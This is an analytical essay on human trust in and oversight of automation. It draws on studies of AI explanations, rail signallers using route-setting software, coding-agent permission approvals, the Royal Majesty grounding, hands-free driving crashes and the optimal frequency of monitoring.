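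Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated its responses as an at least somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions to math problems were especially likely to give this impression. Three participants, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. Kim and colleagues point out that users can't reliably check whether a response is faithful, because that would require access to the model's internal workings.

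An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if people can check it against something else. For example, the populations of Brazil and South America show that Brazil has about half of the continent's people, regardless of how the model reached its answer. But this helps the reader judge only that answer, and gives them little idea whether the model will get the next question right. An explanation can therefore improve someone's reliance on a particular answer without making the model more predictable.

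### Persuasion, effort and missing knowledge

People may take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence. This fits the finding that explanations made people accept right and wrong answers alike and lose interest in asking more questions. But people in Kim's experiment agreed less with explanations that contradicted themselves, and Genc's participants sometimes abandoned a wrong answer that the AI had endorsed. Confident wording also did not raise trust or agreement with the AI's moral verdicts, as it should have if persuasion were all that mattered.

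People are also easily influenced by advice without an explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's leading answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items the model had got right, but did not significantly improve it on items the model had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers. Explanations are therefore not responsible for every wrong answer that people accept, because advice alone can have the same effect.

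Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, that people don't check because checking takes too much effort, explains why so few clicked the links and why making people think first helps. It also explains why a contradiction within a paragraph reduced agreement, since readers could find it easily. It explains less well why people overlooked about 60 per cent of the missing steps, even though the researchers had asked them directly whether a short piece of reasoning contained an error.

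Readers can notice a missing step only if they know it belongs there. A doctor who doesn't know that two drugs interact won't notice that the dosing program's explanation leaves out the interaction, however long they spend reading it. This would also explain why experts in the loan study trusted both systems about as much as the systems deserved. It might also explain the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that people recruited online for small paid tasks tend to benefit less from AI than others do. Park and colleagues suggest another possibility, that readers assume the missing step was too obvious to mention.

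An experiment with the dosing program could separate these accounts. Paying doctors more for each mistake they catch should help if effort is the problem, but not if they don't know about the interaction. Teaching them about the interaction beforehand should help if knowledge is the problem. To test for persuasion, the researchers could show doctors an explanation written for another patient and see whether they still accepted more of the doses. Until someone runs the experiment, the most likely answer is that persuasion makes people more willing to accept advice in general, while effort and missing knowledge stop them from using the explanation to pick out the bad advice.

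People may also have had too little chance to learn when to expect wrong advice. Muir's operators learned how the pump behaved by comparing what it did with what happened to the milk. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues to measure synergy, which is how well people and AI do together compared with the better of the two alone. In experiments with explanations, synergy was greater when people also found out whether each decision had been right (*g* = 0.60, 95 per cent interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, such feedback made no clear difference. The estimate of 0.60 is rough and again comes from comparing different experiments. An earlier survey found that only 6 of 124 studies gave people this feedback. In the others, people had little chance to learn which explanations tended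 to come with wrong advice, and they would need to know that before an explanation could help them predict the next mistake.

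## Field observation and accident reports

Professionals may work with one machine for years and face the consequences of its mistakes, unlike most people in experiments on AI advice. Studying them at work is more realistic, but researchers can't control the machine, so they can't make it perform worse to see whether trust falls.

### Ninety minutes beside a rail signaller

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied signallers on the British railway who used Automated Route Setting, a system that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers rarely turn it off except in extreme disruption. More often they block it on one stretch of track, or set a route themselves before it can.

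The researchers chose two workstations in each of four signalling centres, and watched three sessions at each one. Every session ran from 4:30 to 6 p.m., so that the traffic at a workstation would be nearly the same each time. The 24 sessions covered 21 signallers, because three happened to be on duty twice. All were men with at least five years' experience of the system. An observer recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds:

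| Activity | What counted | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | Using the trackerball or keyboard to control or query the system | 9% | 1–19% |
| Planning | Looking up timetables and delays | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating | Calls and conversations about the current traffic | 8% | 0.4–21% |
| Quiet time | Chatting, reading or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |

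(Signallers at one centre also spent time watching level crossings on camera.)

Signallers sat up and watched for 21 per cent of the time, often with a hand on the trackerball, and leaned back for 27 per cent. They were still monitoring when they leaned back, since they often intervened straight afterwards. None of them left his workstation for as long as three minutes.

After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The average answer to "I trust ARS" was neutral, and three men strongly disagreed. They all agreed that the system performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves, yet only one chose to work without it. The difference in ratings between normal running and disruption looks like the specific trust that Lee and See recommend, but the researchers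 had no separate measure of how well the system performed in either condition.

### Understanding against competence

To relate trust to behaviour, the researchers ranked the three signallers at each workstation by how much they intervened. They excluded repeat sessions and two sessions with serious disruption, then compared the eight lowest interveners with the five highest.

Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the system. They were also more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, that they could rely on it to work properly, and that it would cope with situations they had no reason to expect it to handle. They were less likely to call it unpredictable. Answers about the system's competence did not differ. Signallers with more quiet time found the system easier to understand and, when unsure themselves, had more confidence in its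 decisions.

Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding distinguished the signallers better than reliability or competence did, and that trust in working systems may differ fundamentally from trust in the laboratory. Muir and Moray's operators, by contrast, based their trust mainly on the pump's competence.

The evidence doesn't support such a sharp contrast. The signallers all had similar views of the system's competence, so those views couldn't explain why some intervened more than others, even if competence mattered a great deal to each of them. Muir and Moray had deliberately varied the pump's competence, so their operators' views of it could differ.

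The two groups also differed only slightly more on understanding than on reliability, with a *t* value of 2.57 for the understanding statements combined and 2.43 for the statement about relying on the system. With 13 people, that gap is meaningless. There were 57 comparisons (19 statements for each of three activities), of which about three would reach significance by chance. Nine did, so attitudes and behaviour are probably linked, but it is hard to say which attitude matters most.

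Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that the system "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not indicate the next route. This suggests that general goodwill towards the system played a part in their answers, but they may instead have known it so well that they no longer noticed the omission.

Even if understanding is linked to how often signallers step in, it is uncertain which causes which. A signaller who understands the system may see less need to step in, but one who always sets the route before the automation does has fewer chances to learn how it behaves.

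A 90-minute session may not capture a signaller's habits. One signaller worked at the same workstation on two trouble-free days and intervened far more on one than on the other. Balfe and colleagues also treated interventions as disuse of the automation, although some may have prevented delays. Without knowing which interventions helped, nobody can tell whether the signallers who trusted the automation more were better calibrated.

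Signallers who monitored more did not report lower trust, unlike participants in laboratory studies. However, the groups were small, and signallers who monitored more had less quiet time. Quiet time was related to two of the answers about trust.

### Controllers, engineers and test pilots

Air traffic controllers seem to find "trust" an odd word for their relationship with equipment. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, they care about operational reliability, meaning whether a tool works. British evaluations of the system that warns when aircraft get too close covered nuisance alerts, training and whether controllers found the system acceptable, but never used the word "trust".

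Air traffic controllers do report trust and distrust in automation. In a Dutch survey, over 60 per cent disagreed with a statement that they didn't trust new technology designed to make their job easier. Their managers had expected more distrust than the controllers reported. In a European simulation of new planning tools, controllers would not trust a plan that had one aircraft climb in front of another, and watched such cases closely. The trial's evaluators cited mistrust of the tools as one reason the expected increase in capacity didn't appear.

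Controllers' predictions about their own trust may be a poor guide to their behavior. In interviews with four controllers about future automation, one said, "The tool would never be trustworthy again if it failed." Yet controllers came to rely on the conflict-warning system despite its known faults. The two attitudes may be compatible, because a warning system that sometimes goes off needlessly leaves the controller in charge, whereas when a tool that has been doing the work fails, the controller must take over at a critical moment.

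Ashleigh (2002), in *Trust in Human Supervisory Control Domains*, found that control room engineers also thought about trust in terms of the context they were working in, and put more emphasis on making it observable. Ashleigh recommends continuous, visible feedback between colleagues and between people and systems. This is compatible with Muir's advice, but it covers much more than letting operators see what the machine is doing, since much of the thesis concerns trust within teams.

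Lyons, Ho and colleagues reported in 2016 that test pilots' trust in a prototype collision-avoidance system depended on false alarms, performance, transparency and familiarity with the manoeuvre. Their study was qualitative and did not examine how much these factors changed the pilots' use of the system.

People who work with automation in these occupations care about both understanding it and whether it works. The rail study is weak evidence that competence matters less outside the laboratory.

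### Approving what a coding agent does

Companies that sell AI agents can observe far more people than a researcher in a signalling centre can, though in much less detail. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs for users. Until August 2026, it asked permission before each action by default, but users could let it act without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop.

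Experienced users approved more actions unseen, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic explains that someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. More frequent interruptions therefore need not mean less trust. Experienced users work rather like the signallers, leaving the automation on and correcting it now and then.

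Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Some may have changed the default only because they had discovered the setting. The people who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to stay, so the average could rise even if nobody's trust had changed.

Many interruptions had little to do with distrust. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. The agent's own model sorted these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

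Users' knowledge of the task also affects how much they delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Experts may trust the agent more, but they also write more precise instructions and know what to ask it to verify, so the number of actions doesn't show how much of the difference comes from trust and how much from skill.

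Individual approvals are even weaker evidence of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. Users could reasonably trust the agent with a routine command and not with a plan, but many may have stopped reading the requests.

Approving 97 per cent of commands could be sensible, since most are safe, provided people refuse the dangerous ones. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. If they had refused at random, at the 3 per cent rate of ordinary users, about 32 would have refused it, so the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent. But the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session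 to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

That fall looks like the fading attention that Bainbridge described, but it could also arise because people who click through requests without reading them reach their fiftieth sooner. The testers had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Trust requires some vulnerability, so it is doubtful that they were trusting anything when they approved commands that couldn't hurt them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that the requests work badly.

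Approving a single action is therefore very weak evidence of trust. Choosing not to be asked is better evidence because the user deliberately exposes their work to the agent's mistakes, though they may simply be impatient. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default on several plans, which would raise the share of actions that users never see without changing anyone's opinion of the agent.

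### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the voyage from equipment, records and testimony.

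According to a letter from the NTSB, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot had not been programmed to recognise the change, and it stopped correcting for wind and current. For more than 30 hours the ship drifted off course by an average of about half a mile an hour.

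According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver signaled the problem by chirping for one second, like a wristwatch, and then displaying "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what these letters meant but testified that they hadn't seen them.

The chief officer detected something on the radar at about the time and place where he expected the first buoy of the shipping lane. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action.

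The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training by the cruise line, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. In another letter, the NTSB linked the officers' performance to "error-inducing deficiencies" in the design. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate system that finds a position from radio stations on land, but the autopilot was not configured to compare the two. *On Your Watch*, a later analysis of the grounding, also examines what the automation contributed and how to make such systems better team players.

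The second officer had preferred the GPS to his own eyes and his lookouts' reports before anything had gone visibly wrong, so the accident isn't the only evidence of overtrust. He might also have lied about the buoy because he didn't want to admit to the master that he had missed it.

Investigators can't always reconstruct what a crew checked or heard, though. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with a GPS position that was off by at least 15 miles a few hours later. The NTSB also learned after its hearing that a fishing boat had radioed a cruise ship that evening, intending to say that large cruise ships didn't usually go there. Nobody had asked the second officer whether he was listening to that channel, and by then he had left the country.

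Muir's theory fits the grounding well. The master visited the bridge several times to check the ship's progress. He looked at positions on the chart and a map on the radar screen, but both depended on the GPS receiver and would have shown the ship on course whether or not it was.

### Two crashes with hands-free driving

In early 2024, two drivers of Ford Mustang Mach-Es crashed into stationary vehicles while using BlueCruise, which provides hands-free steering and speed control but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both crashes.

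In San Antonio, a car travelling at 74.7 miles an hour at night hit a stopped Honda and killed its driver, moments after a vehicle ahead had swerved out of the lane. In Philadelphia, a car travelling at 72.4 miles an hour in a 45-mile-an-hour work zone hit two stopped cars and killed both of their drivers. Investigators found no record that the driver or the system braked or steered before either impact.

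BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes, but in San Antonio the driver could look away repeatedly because brief glances at the road reset the warning timer. The system also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at something in the same line of sight, so the Philadelphia driver could have used a phone without setting off a warning. The NTSB called for better driver monitoring, changes to BlueCruise, and federal performance standards.

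The NTSB's probable cause, quoted in Collision Repair Mag, was that the driver in San Antonio failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. The distraction is well established, because investigators had evidence of where the driver was looking. Attributing it to overreliance explains less than it seems to, because the NTSB describes overreliance as excess dependence and a failure to monitor the system properly, which is largely the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The driver may have trusted BlueCruise to stop for the Honda, or may not have thought about it at all.

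The Philadelphia crash is even harder to attribute to trust. The NTSB blamed impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction that it traced to overreliance and misuse, but drunk drivers also look at their phones in cars with no automation. The investigation clearly shows that the safeguards allowed these drivers to stop watching. Investigators study only drives that end in a crash, so they can't show how many other drivers looked away just as often and arrived safely, or how much hands-free driving increases the risk.

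### How often should anyone check?

Human factors researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring a reliable machine too little to notice its faults. Their most cited evidence is a 1993 study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people missed automation failures. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Moray drew on a 1999 re-analysis of that study to defend operators who check a reliable machine less often. He concluded that the people in the study had probably been monitoring optimally. The study had measured how many faults they detected, but complacency concerns how often they looked.

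A simple calculation shows how often an operator should look. Suppose each check costs an operator *c* in lost attention, faults occur at a rate of *λ* an hour, and an unnoticed fault costs *h* an hour. If the operator checks every *T* hours, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the cost per hour is roughly

*c* / *T* + *λhT* / 2

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / *λh*)

With *c* = 1, *h* = 200 and a fault every 100 hours, the operator should check once an hour. If the machine improves to one fault every 10,000 hours, the operator need check only once every ten hours. An observer who saw only the drop in checking might call the operator complacent, though checking less is the right response to a better machine. Hourly checks would also miss nine out of ten faults that last six minutes.

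Moray, Inagaki and Parasuraman later called people complacent if they check less often than an optimal strategy requires, sceptical if they check more often, and "eutactic" if they check exactly as often as it requires. By this definition, nobody can show that an operator was complacent without first working out how often they should have checked. Operators seldom know the fault rate of a very reliable machine, so they have difficulty working this out too. The three researchers also accepted that in aircraft or power stations people want operators to be more sceptical than the optimum, but did not say by how much.

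This defence doesn't clear the officers of the Royal Majesty. They plotted the ship's position every hour, often enough to catch a drift of half a mile an hour, but they took each position from the same failed receiver. They needed to check it against a different source more than they needed to check it more often. A careful comparison with Loran-C would have taken a minute or two, and a wrong position could lose the ship.

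In the Ford, the time available was much shorter. At 74.7 miles an hour a car covers about 33 metres a second, so a driver must watch the road almost continuously to be able to stop for a vehicle that comes into view a few seconds ahead. This is true even if the automation rarely fails, but drivers who see it work for hours have good reason to check less. It may be fair to call the San Antonio driver complacent, but the system required sustained monitoring, which people are known to do badly.

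Moray concluded that designers should pay more attention to alarms. An alarm has to be more reliable than the machine it watches and must rarely go off needlessly, or people won't trust it. Training can teach operators to check at the best rate, but it can't guarantee that they catch every fault. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty had a switch to set off an external alarm when it lost the satellites, but nobody had connected an alarm to it.
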